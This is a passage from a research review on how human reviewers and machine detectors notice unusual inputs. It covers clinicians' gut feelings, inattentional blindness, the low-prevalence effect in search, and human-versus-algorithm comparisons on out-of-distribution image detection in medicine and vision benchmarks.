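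For rare diseases, even a fairly weak hunch can be useful. In Flanders, a doctor's gut feeling raised the chance of a serious infection from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23. That may justify a second examination but not necessarily a hospital admission. Van den Bruel and Thompson also describe a rule that treats a child as possibly seriously ill if the doctor has a gut feeling or the child has any of three other signs, such as breathlessness. The rule had a detection rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 13%.

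It is less clear whether a gut feeling adds anything to the ordinary signs of illness. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, studied 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling for about 20% of them, compared with about 3% of all the children in the Flemish study, so the English clinicians were probably using the term more loosely. After the researchers accounted for other factors, a gut feeling did not predict hospital admission or a return visit with worse symptoms, though it did predict whether the clinician prescribed antibiotics.

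The clinicians' gut feelings largely followed findings they had already recorded. The strongest predictor of a gut feeling was a crackling sound in the chest, and a model using that and other recorded details could predict which patients would prompt one with an AUROC of 82%. The cancer studies have a similar problem, because symptoms such as weight loss were among the most common triggers. Much of what doctors call a hunch in these studies may therefore be ordinary diagnosis.

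*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that a sense of alarm did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection in feverish children at an emergency department. A sense of reassurance was more useful because it helped rule infection out. For a reviewer, that would mean noticing when the feeling that everything fits is missing, as well as noticing active worry.

Nurses' worry may also be a warning sign, and one hospital warning system uses it indirectly by tracking nurses' behaviour. In the English study, nurse practitioners reported a gut feeling for 27% of children and GPs for 18%. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the children's symptoms and other factors, and having gut feelings more often is not evidence of greater accuracy. Turnbull and colleagues noted that interview studies had stressed the importance of intuition in nursing,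 but that there were few figures on how well gut feelings predict patients' outcomes.

### Missing misses and false alarms

Much of the evidence for intuition comes from interviews, which are vulnerable to hindsight. The doctors in *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection* discussed a case within about three to eight days, but still had trouble remembering details and had to consult their files. In another interview study on meningitis, the average delay was 61 weeks. By then everyone knew that the child had been seriously ill, which makes it easy to remember a vague unease as a clear warning.

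Interviewers may choose people who believe in their hunches. For *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 GPs who were invited because they had already referred patients on a gut feeling. Such interviews can explain how doctors use hunches, but they can't provide a false alarm rate.

Some GPs told researchers that they left gut feelings out of their referral letters, so medical records can't be used to count how many hunches were right or wrong. Misses can also go uncounted because, as Wolfe points out, a patient whose cancer a radiologist overlooked may never return to the clinic, and then nobody learns of the error.

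The Flemish and Spanish studies avoid the problem of hindsight, because the doctors recorded their feelings before anyone knew the outcome. They also counted false alarms. But doctors look harder for disease when they are worried. In the Norwegian study, GPs ordered investigations for 89.5% of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 30.6% of the rest. Some patients in the second group probably had cancers that went undiagnosed during the study, and they would be counted as patients the GP had been right not to worry about. The true detection rate may therefore be lower than 71%.

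### What the observer needs

All three processes depend on knowing what is normal. Van den Bruel and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, argue that gut feelings depend much more on this knowledge than on knowledge of the serious disease itself. That is encouraging for detecting new categories, since nobody can study examples of a disease that has yet to appear.

Sometimes a non-expert knows best what is normal. In Flanders, one of the strongest triggers of a doctor's gut feeling was a parent's concern that a child's illness was different from earlier ones, which raised the odds of such a feeling about 36-fold. A reviewer who sees only an image and a diagnosis can't use a parent's knowledge of the child.

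Evidence on whether professional experience improves hunches is mixed. In a Dutch study that Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues reviewed, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling by GPs with more than 15 years' experience turned out to have cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced GPs. In Flanders, senior doctors had fewer gut feelings than junior ones, and theirs were no more accurate.

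People must also be paying attention to something to recognise that it is unfamiliar. Standing told the students to concentrate on every photograph, and Bruner and Postman asked their participants to report everything on the card. Reviewers usually have another task, such as checking a diagnosis, and this may make them overlook something in plain view, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness.

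Finally, observers need to be free to say that none of the available answers fits. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise an answer to give. When people knew little, they often gave an answer they weren't confident in, because one vague enough to be safe would have been almost uninformative. They could avoid this dilemma when "don't know" was an option. A reviewer who has to choose one of a classifier's eight diagnoses cannot even give a vague answer.

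Letting people report that something is unfamiliar helps only if somebody acts on the report. Some GPs said that they had referred patients because of a gut feeling, that specialists had rejected the referrals for lack of clinical evidence, and that the patients later turned out to have cancer. Denmark's referral pathway for patients with vague but serious symptoms does accept a gut feeling as a reason for referral, and it was the second most common reason GPs gave.

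## When people miss unusual things in plain view

Inattentional blindness can affect a large share of observers. In Simons and Chabris's basketball experiment, about half of the people counting passes between players in white shirts did not notice a person in a gorilla suit.

### Gorillas, guns and misplaced sentences

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers that looked for the effect among doctors, nurses and students. In the best known of these, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search sets of CT scans for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training who did the same task. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had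 looked directly at it. In other settings, people also tend to miss oversized objects that neural networks find.

Williams and colleagues used real medical findings instead of a gorilla, which has no bearing on a patient's health. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a large breast mass, which lay outside the chest wall and therefore outside the area the radiologists were searching. Thirty-three of them failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes.

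Even a threat to the observer can go unnoticed. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, Simons and Schlosser (2017) tested 100 trainees and 75 experienced officers at a police academy in Illinois. Each had to approach a parked car and give the driver a ticket or a warning for ignoring a stop sign. A handgun lay in full view on the passenger side of the dashboard, but 58% of the trainees and 33% of the officers did not notice it. Whether the driver was polite or hostile made little difference. The trainees had already spent several hours practising vehicle stops, some of them with threatening drivers.

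Danger may make unusual things somewhat easier to notice. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people judged whether photographs of roads showed safe driving conditions. Only 10% failed to report a child running towards the road, but more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it, even though pedestrians were relevant to the task.

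The same kind of error occurs in reading. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For 44 of the doctors, it was a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them marked or mentioned it. For the other 46, a description of the bones included a sentence saying that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light, and only 22% of them noticed it.

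The sentence about the pupils would be normal in the notes of a physical examination, but it is out of place here because a scan can't show how pupils react to light. The quotation would be odd in any medical document. A reviewer who reliably spots absurd inputs may therefore still miss familiar material in the wrong place. Doctors who noticed something odd also rarely acted on it, since only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department.

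### Who notices what

People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are attending to. In an experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, people tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones. They noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when they tracked the white shapes. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) used a similar task and found that 29% of people missed the unexpected shape when it had the colour they were tracking, compared with 87% when it had the colour they were ignoring.

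Simons and Schlosser describe a study that also found the effect in a driving simulator. Drivers followed signals of one colour and ignored those of another. When a motorcycle appeared unexpectedly, 7% of drivers hit it if it was the colour they were following, and 36% if it was the colour they were ignoring. Detectors show a parallel effect, as Anthony and colleagues found with ink on skin photographs.

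Hults and colleagues suggest that a radiologist searching for something light on an X-ray may also be more likely to notice light anomalies than dark ones. If so, a busy reviewer won't always spot far novelty more easily than near novelty, because an input that looks very different may be easier to filter out. The *Doctor Who* quotation doesn't necessarily contradict this, because both odd sentences were in text that the doctors had to read, so they couldn't filter out either one by colour or position. The quotation was also the one that made no medical sense.

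Employers can't easily select people who will notice the unexpected. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles, covering 74 groups of people, that found little association between noticing and scores on standard tests of ability, including working memory, fluid intelligence and the ability to ignore distractions. In one experiment in *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, people who were better at ignoring known distractions were no more or less likely to miss an unexpected object.

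Experience is a less consistent predictor of who will notice. Experienced police officers noticed the gun more often than trainees did, and *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* mentions that skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla. But in a filmed operation that Hults and colleagues describe, 83% of medical students noticed the patient's head move, compared with 42% of anaesthetists. The anaesthetists may have had a narrower idea of what to attend to. In the largest medical study, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and those with more experience did no better.

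In the study of radiology reports, 61% of senior doctors and 43% of residents noticed the odd sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one.

### What these experiments measure

Hults and colleagues argue that many of the medical studies don't isolate inattentional blindness. A clear test has to meet three conditions:

- The object must be completely unexpected.
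- People must be able to do their main task without noticing it.
- The researchers must measure noticing directly, for example by asking about it.

People who know that odd things may appear will reserve some attention for them, so the experiment measures how well they divide their attention. Hults and colleagues found at least one reason for doubt in each of the 14 papers. Drew and colleagues, for example, did not specify which answers counted as noticing the gorilla. The scan with the breast mass also showed swollen lymph nodes, so a radiologist who found one abnormality might have started looking for more. The study of radiology reports, which is not among the 14, has similar problems. The doctors' task was to describe abnormalities, and nobody asked them directly whether they had noticed the odd sentence.

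The reason for a miss matters for prevention, though not to the patient. Ability tests predict how well people divide their attention, but not who notices something completely unexpected. Reviewers who know that unusual inputs sometimes arrive are also dividing their attention, so the medical studies may be a better guide to their work than a purer laboratory test.

Nartker and colleagues question whether people who report noticing nothing saw nothing. In five experiments with more than 25,000 people, they added questions about the object people said they had missed. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared to the left or right. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people then had to choose a side, 64% chose correctly, as expected if 27% knew the answer and the rest guessed. In a later experiment,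 even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

People were also cautious about saying they had noticed something. In the largest experiment, 71% of people shown an extra shape reported it, and 7% of those not shown one also reported one. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0 and a criterion 0.45 standard deviations stricter than neutral. With a neutral criterion, the same sensitivity would produce 84% correct reports and 16% false ones. On this model, almost half of the apparent blindness comes from reluctance to report what was seen.

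However, the remaining information was often weak. When the object moved across the screen for five seconds, people who had denied seeing it could not say which side it had been on. Their d′ for its shape was 0.23, equivalent to choosing correctly between two equally likely shapes about 55% of the time. A reviewer could hardly act on that, and the researchers could ask these follow-up questions only because they knew what had appeared. But people's confidence did predict their accuracy, so letting reviewers rate how unusual a case seems might preserve information that a yes-or-no question would lose.

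### When targets are rare

The low-prevalence effect, by contrast, concerns things that people are deliberately looking for. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), Wolfe and colleagues were the first to examine how target frequency affects search. When the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target.

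In the earlier example of two reviewers with a d′ of 2, a criterion one standard deviation stricter cut the detection rate from 84% to 50% and the false alarm rate from 16% to 2%. If sensitivity stayed the same in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a criterion about 0.95 standard deviations stricter.

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Let π be the share of cases that contain a target, and let t be the strength of the evidence, measured from the midpoint between the curves for targets and non-targets. Evidence of strength t favours a target by a factor of exp(d′t), while non-targets outnumber targets by (1 − π)/π to one. The two considerations balance at

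t = ln((1 − π)/π) / d′

When half of the cases contain a target, t is zero and the criterion is neutral. When 1% do and d′ is 2, t is 2.3. These are the results for 10,000 cases with 100 targets:

| Criterion | Targets missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| One standard deviation stricter | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 2.3 standard deviations stricter | 90 | 5 | 95 |

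An observer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss 90% of the targets. That is a bad result if a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm, but an observer who counts all errors equally has no reason to do otherwise.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1–30% of trials contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. The average change in criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means people were more reluctant to report rare targets. The measure g divides the change by the variation between observers, so it does not mean the criterion rose by 1.8 units on the d′ scale.

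Sensitivity did not change reliably. The estimate was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37.

The true change in criterion may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger changes, which can happen when small studies are published mainly if their results are striking. Caruso and colleagues also excluded more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons for insufficient data. The direction of the change is much less doubtful, because the range they predict for future studies, from −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative.

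The change was about 0.97 larger on the same scale when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, although the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In one set of experiments on recognising cancerous blood cells, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare cells when they received feedback, but not reliably when they didn't. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead broadened their idea of a category as its members became rarer.

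Reviewers who seldom find out whether they were right may therefore show a weaker effect than laboratory participants. But novel inputs may be rarer than the targets in most of these experiments, which typically appeared in 2–5% of trials. Larger drops in target frequency were associated with larger changes in criterion.

### Unfamiliar forms and unexpected moments

People in a low-prevalence experiment know what the target looks like, but airport screeners must also find weapons in forms they have not seen before. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) explains that screeners compare what they see with a template, a mental representation of the target. Training mainly makes these templates more robust. It helps more with homemade bombs than with guns and knives, probably because screeners have more to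 learn about the bombs.

Some of what people learn applies only to the examples they practised with. Donnelly and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by McCarley and colleagues in which practice made people much better at identifying targets in X-rayed bags, but part of the improvement was tied to specific images. Practice also did not make people more likely to look at the target. Screeners' scores on familiar test images may therefore overstate how well they will recognise a new weapon.

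*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study in which Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well pilots' training prepared them for emergencies. The pilots handled emergencies well when these came as they had rehearsed them, but poorly when they came as a surprise, even though they had learned the right responses. Similarly, a test in which reviewers know that the next batch contains odd cases could overstate how well they perform without that warning.

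People can also miss an unexpected event when their attention is elsewhere. Simons and Schlosser describe an early simulator study in which four airline pilots were landing with flight information projected into their view when another jet appeared on the runway. Two never saw it and landed anyway. The other two tried to abort the landing but acted too late.

### Remedies for each cause

When people's attention is elsewhere, the most direct remedy is to make looking for the unusual thing part of their task. In pilot testing for the study of radiology reports, people told to look for the inserted text found it easily. Hults and colleagues describe another study, in which neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one lesion in an average of 55 or 56 of the patients. But such specific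 instructions are possible only when someone already knows what might be there.

A lighter workload can also help people notice unusual things. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay near the edge of the picture. Of those who only watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who also had to count the instruments' movements.

Other suggestions have less support. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends checklists, short breaks and fewer interruptions, but a checklist directs attention only to its items. Hults and colleagues suggest a second reviewer with a different goal, who might look for what the first ignores. According to earlier research that Kates and colleagues cite, knowing about inattentional blindness does not seem to protect people from it.

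A strict criterion is easier to change, but loosening it usually produces more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues asked students to search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Some students were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers and that this was twice as many as most people missed. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. In a second experiment, students received false feedback about both misses and false alarms, and they raised more false alarms without missing fewer cancers.

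In a later experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses. The participants were students with no medical training, so the effect may not carry over to radiologists, who already know why finding cancer matters.

Another approach is to ask people to choose the item that most resembles the target, rather than decide whether a target is present. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe an experiment in which this eliminated the low-prevalence effect. However, with this method people select something in every display, including the many without a target. When people in a later study also had to decide whether the item they had chosen was a target, the effect returned. A reviewer could pick out the strangest case in each batch, but would still have to decide whether it was strange enough to stop.

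Selecting people by ability may work better for searches for rare targets than it does for inattentional blindness. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students and found that five measures together explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. Most of that came from how well the students did the same search when targets were common, which had a correlation of 0.67 with how well they found rare ones and so could explain about 45% of the variation by itself. The correlations for working memory, vigilance and attentional control were all just under 0.3. An employer would probably learn more from a trial of the job than from general ability tests.

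Becker and colleagues tested a remedy that improved detection without noticeably increasing false alarms. They added trials, called probes, that contained a target, and showed people afterwards where it was. In one experiment, probes raised the detection rate for other targets from 68% to 76%. Many countries require something similar in airport screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards.

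The benefit depended on what the probes contained. In another experiment, people searched for two rare letters, T and O, and some participants saw the same letter in every probe. They became better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment explained this by showing that people given probes looked first at items resembling the letter most common in the probes. They did not inspect more items. Bruner and Postman's trick cards left open whether practice with one type of oddity helps with another, and for these letters it did not.

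Planting known odd cases in a reviewer's workload should therefore help mainly with similar cases, though they don't have to be identical. An earlier experiment found a benefit when the probes contained different guns and knives from the ones people later had to find. More varied and less predictable simulator training has also helped pilots respond to surprises. This suggests planting many kinds of oddity at irregular intervals, but none of these experiments tested whether that would help reviewers notice a kind that nobody had thought to include.

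## People and machines tested on the same unusual inputs

Few studies have tested people and machines on the same unusual inputs, and most of those measured whether each could still name or find an object. Only two tested whether people and machines could separate inputs of known kinds from the rest, one using small photographs and the other using images of skin lesions.

### Small photographs

In April 2021, a researcher sorted 3,780 photographs into familiar images, which came from the ten CIFAR-10 classes (such as cat, ship and truck), and novel ones, which came from CIFAR-100. The screen showed 20 images at a time, about half of them novel, and the researcher clicked on those that seemed to belong to one of the ten classes. The researcher knew the class names but did not look at the training images. The AUROC over three sessions was 95.9%.

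A detector achieved an AUROC of 98.5% on the same task. It used Mahalanobis distance on the features of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The detector's developers trained the transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, and then on CIFAR-10. In 2018, Hein and colleagues reached only about 85% on the same pair of datasets with CIFAR-10 classifiers.

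These figures seem to put the detector ahead of the person, but they measure different things. The detector gave each image a score, whereas a click is a yes-or-no answer, so many pairs of one novel and one familiar image end in a tie. If a tie counts as half, the AUROC becomes

AUROC = (H + 1 − F) / 2

where H is the share of novel images the person rejected and F is the share of familiar images the person rejected. The researcher's 95.9% therefore means an average error rate of 4.1% across the two groups. At the threshold where the detector caught 95% of the novel images, it wrongly flagged 6.9% of the familiar ones. The same formula gives it 94.1%, slightly less than the person.

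If the researcher made both kinds of error equally often and the usual normal distributions apply, d′ was about 3.5, and graded answers would have given an AUROC of about 99.3%. A single point on the ROC curve can't confirm this estimate, but the estimate shows that 95.9% is not the limit of human performance.

The larger problem is that the only participant belonged to the team reporting the detector's results. Some of the errors may also come from the test itself. For example, it counts CIFAR-100's "pickup truck" class as novel even though "truck" is one of the ten familiar classes.

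Adults already know what a pickup truck or a kangaroo looks like, and ImageNet-21k, the transformer's training data, probably includes most of the supposedly novel classes. The test therefore measured how well each could judge whether familiar things belonged to a list of ten classes, rather than how well they handled anything truly unknown. A reviewer faces the same task when a familiar disease is missing from a classifier's list.

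### Skin diseases missing from the training data

The 2019 skin challenge offers a more realistic comparison. Combalia and colleagues recruited 18 dermatologists with at least two years of daily experience in dermoscopy, which means examining skin with a magnifying lens. The dermatologists practised on three sets of 30 images from the training data, then completed 82 rounds of 30 images. For each image, they chose one of the eight diagnoses in the training data or "not trained". About five images in each round showed diseases absent from the training data, but the dermatologists did not know the proportions.

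These are the shares of images that the dermatologists and the algorithms classified correctly:

| Correct answer | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Actinic keratosis (sun-damaged, scaly skin) | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Dermatofibroma (a benign nodule) | 50% | 33% | 73% |
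| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms did better than the dermatologists on five of the eight trained diagnoses, but the average algorithm was clearly better on only two, basal cell carcinoma and moles. The claim that algorithms outperform dermatologists on routine cases therefore depends on choosing one of the best algorithms, which were also the worst at recognising untrained diseases.

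The scoring may have contributed to this. The challenge ranked algorithms by average accuracy over the nine categories, so the untrained category counted for only a ninth of the score. An algorithm that chose "not trained" more often risked lowering its accuracy in the other eight.

Several teams tried to recognise diseases their models had not been trained on. The best team overall added a category trained on outside images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. Others let their model reject all eight diagnoses, or used the entropy of its predictions. The top algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the images of these diseases in the full test set.

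The top 25 algorithms recognised 11% of the images of untrained diseases on average, which Combalia and colleagues describe as similar to guessing among nine categories. But guessing would also label 11% of the images of trained diseases "not trained". The top 25 made that mistake on 2% to 8% of images, depending on the diagnosis. With the mix of diagnoses in the dermatologists' rounds, the algorithms' false alarm rate would be about 4%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6, compared with 0 for guessing.

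The algorithms could therefore separate the two groups slightly, and they also had a strict criterion for flagging images. Loosening it would not have been enough, because an algorithm with a d′ of 0.6 and a neutral criterion would catch about 60% of untrained images and wrongly flag about 40% of the others.

Combalia and colleagues found that the dermatologists also had a higher AUROC for this category, so they were not just more willing to choose it. The 95% confidence interval for their detection rate was 17% to 35%, well above the algorithms' average.

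The dermatologists missed about three quarters of the images of diseases absent from the training data, although "not trained" was on the list of answers and was the correct answer for about one image in six. One reason may be that their practice images came from the training data, so they had no practice in choosing that answer. They also saw only still images, whereas in a clinic they could touch the skin and ask how long the lesion had been there.

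A clinic that used the algorithms' labels to decide on biopsies would have cut into many harmless lesions. On average, the top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of images from categories they hadn't been trained on as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. They labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma and 31% of normal variations in the skin, such as darker patches, as melanoma.

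The algorithms lost more accuracy when the images came from a different clinic than when new diseases were added. Their median accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, was 68% on images from a Vienna collection used in an earlier challenge. It was 49% on images of the same diagnoses from Barcelona, which Combalia and colleagues chose to be closer to everyday practice, and 42% when they added diseases the algorithms hadn't been trained on. The dermatologists' rounds had the same mix of images as the whole test set, so their results don't show whether people cope better with a change of clinic.

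### Newer medical detectors

That comparison used algorithms from 2019, but doctors still rely on it. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, cites the challenge as evidence that diagnoses missing from the training data are especially hard, and warns that a system may answer confidently when it would be safer to defer.

Later teams have designed detectors for this problem. Roy and colleagues had images of 199 rare skin conditions. They trained on some of the conditions, giving each its own "abstain" class instead of combining them into one. This worked better than the leading methods that also train on outliers. Their test included only rare conditions that were not used in training. They point out that a clinic would also see some of the rare conditions that were, so the test may underestimate how well the method would work in practice.

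In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a detector on CLIP that compares the whole image, and enlarged patches of it, with the names of the known diseases. They trained it with patches from the edges of lesions as sample outliers. Plain background skin would be too easy to tell from a lesion, whereas an unknown disease may look much like a known one.

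On a test with 40 known and 158 unknown skin conditions, the detector's AUROC was 73.3%, compared with 63.1% to 71.9% for eight other detectors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images of known conditions, it rejected only 25.5% of images of unknown ones. A second test used the eight diagnoses of the 2019 challenge, four as known and four as unknown. The AUROC was 85.8%, and the detector rejected about 44% of images of unknown diseases while again accepting 95% of images of known ones.

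These detectors have probably improved on the 2019 algorithms, which caught 11% with a false alarm rate of about 4%. The first test's detection rate, though close to 26%, does not show that they have caught up with dermatologists, because the images and the lists of known diseases were different and no dermatologists took part.

Detection can be much better for other kinds of medical image. In *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024) classified blood cells with a diffusion model. Their program adds noise to the image of a cell, tries to predict that noise under each cell type, and chooses the type with the smallest error. They left one cell type out of training and tested whether the program was less certain about those cells. The AUROC was 98.2% for blasts (immature blood cells) and 99.0% for erythroblasts (immature red blood cells).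 An ordinary vision transformer reached 69.8% and 91.8%.

Ten blood specialists in this study also judged whether images were real or produced by the model, though they were not asked to pick out the cell types missing from training. Each saw 288 images, and they were right 52.3% of the time, little better than guessing. In that sense they failed to detect images from a new source. But the images resembled real cells closely enough that the specialists agreed with the intended cell type 98.6% of the time, so the failure would have done little harm to a diagnosis.

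Deltadahl and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with that of six human experts. The model's confidence was better than the experts' combined confidence at predicting which images an individual expert would classify correctly. This could help a laboratory decide which cells need a second opinion. However, the comparison concerns hard images of known cell types, so it is only weak evidence of whether an expert would recognise an unknown type.

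### Distorted images

A longer line of research compares how well people and networks name objects in distorted photographs. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found people more robust than the networks of the time to nearly all the distortions they tried. By 2021, when they published a larger collection of human answers, some networks matched or exceeded people on distortions the networks had not been trained on.

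Xu and colleagues used that collection in 2026 for the scale described earlier, which grades distortions by how much they reduce people's accuracy. The data cover 16 object categories and 65 combinations of distortion and severity, with four people tested on each combination. People did no better than chance on 11 of the 65. The researchers excluded these when comparing people with 31 models, because the errors of two observers who are both guessing have no meaningful pattern to compare.

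The models were usually more accurate than people on clean or barely distorted images. On harder images, which group did better depended on the type of distortion. People often did better under heavy blur, for example, but not consistently when contrast was low or only fine detail remained. Human accuracy also varied less across types of distortion.

Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people and models fail on the same images. Two observers who are both usually right will agree often by chance, so the measure, called error consistency, corrects for this:

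EC = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The chance level is p_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the two observers' accuracies. If each observer is right on 80% of images, they should agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, the error consistency is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

People's errors were more consistent with one another's than with those of almost any model, even when the images were only mildly distorted. A model's accuracy did not reliably predict how closely its errors resembled people's. On mildly distorted images, vision transformers were often more accurate than older types of network, but their errors were less like people's.

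Such differences could help a hospital, because a reviewer who fails on different images from the model can correct some of its mistakes. They also make the model's failures harder to anticipate, because a photograph that looks clear enough to classify to a reviewer may not be clear enough for the model.

### Objects in unusual positions

An object looks quite different when turned over, even though its parts stay in place. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people computer-generated pictures of 51 objects, upright or rotated, with no background. For each picture, people chose between the correct name and a wrong one, which was usually a name that a strong image classifier had ranked highly.

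With upright objects, four of the five image classifiers tested made no mistakes, and people were right 98.0% of the time. With rotated objects and no time limit, people were right 98.9% of the time and the best classifier 70.1%. Most of the vision-language models also did worse on rotated objects. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, an early vision-language model now more than two years old, reached 97.7%, so not all AI systems have this weakness.

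The choice of pictures made the gap between people and networks look larger. About half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network had misclassified, which could put networks in general at a disadvantage. On the rotated pictures that the other network had classified correctly, the best image classifier scored 82%, and people were still right almost every time.

People lost much of their advantage over the networks in recognising rotated objects when each picture appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise. Without a time limit, they took two seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising an object in an unusual position takes extra mental steps. Even when short of time, their participants made different mistakes from the networks.

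Reviewers normally have more than 150 milliseconds per image, but these results are a reason not to rush them so much that they can only glance at each one.

### Coping with an odd input and noticing it

Participants in the distortion and rotation tests had to choose a name for what they saw. Neither test asked them whether anything about the picture was unusual, or recorded whether they had noticed the blur or the strange angle. A person may notice that an object is blurred without being able to name it, or may recognise an upside-down chair so easily that the angle hardly seems worth reporting.

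A classifier's correct answer doesn't show whether its inputs have changed. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a robust classifier might keep giving correct diagnoses for years without anyone learning that the images are different.

These tests are therefore most useful for judging what happens after an unusual input has gone undetected. They suggest that a person with enough time will often still correctly identify a familiar object in an unfamiliar view. A classifier may too, depending on the model and the distortion.

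### Objects of the wrong size

At least one kind of oddity makes objects harder to find for people but not for networks. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues asked people to search pictures of scenes for particular objects. People often missed an object whose size did not fit the rest of the scene, even when it was larger and more conspicuous than usual, and even when they looked straight at it. The deep neural networks in the study did not have this difficulty.

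*In Plain Sight*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the research, gives the example of an enormous blue toothbrush. A toothbrush that size is easy to see and may be in a suitable place, but a person searching for one looks for something small.

Eckstein and colleagues regard this as a useful strategy rather than a defect. People use the scene to work out how large the object should be and discount things of the wrong size. In ordinary life, something shaped like a toothbrush but as large as a broom is almost certainly not a toothbrush. The strategy saves effort and prevents mistakes, and it fails only when the object really is the wrong size, which is rare.

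Unlike in the gorilla experiments, people here knew what they were looking for. Size may still have played a part when radiologists missed the gorilla in the CT scans.

The giant toothbrush is a contextual oddity. The networks found it, but this doesn't show that they could tell it was odd. A network that is largely insensitive to scale will find a toothbrush of any size, and for the same reason it may not detect that one of them is as large as a broom. To flag the picture as unusual, a detector would need to represent how large toothbrushes normally are compared with the objects around them. People have that knowledge, and in this task it led them to overlook the toothbrush.

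### Images that only the model can classify

A distortion can also leave the model right when people can no longer tell what the image shows. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, created such images deliberately. An ordinary adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes the model give a wrong answer. Borji reversed both conditions and looked for an altered image x′ such that

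‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

where x is the original image, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. The search repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the classifier more certain of the correct label. Whenever the altered image comes closer to the original than ε, the search pushes it back out to that distance.

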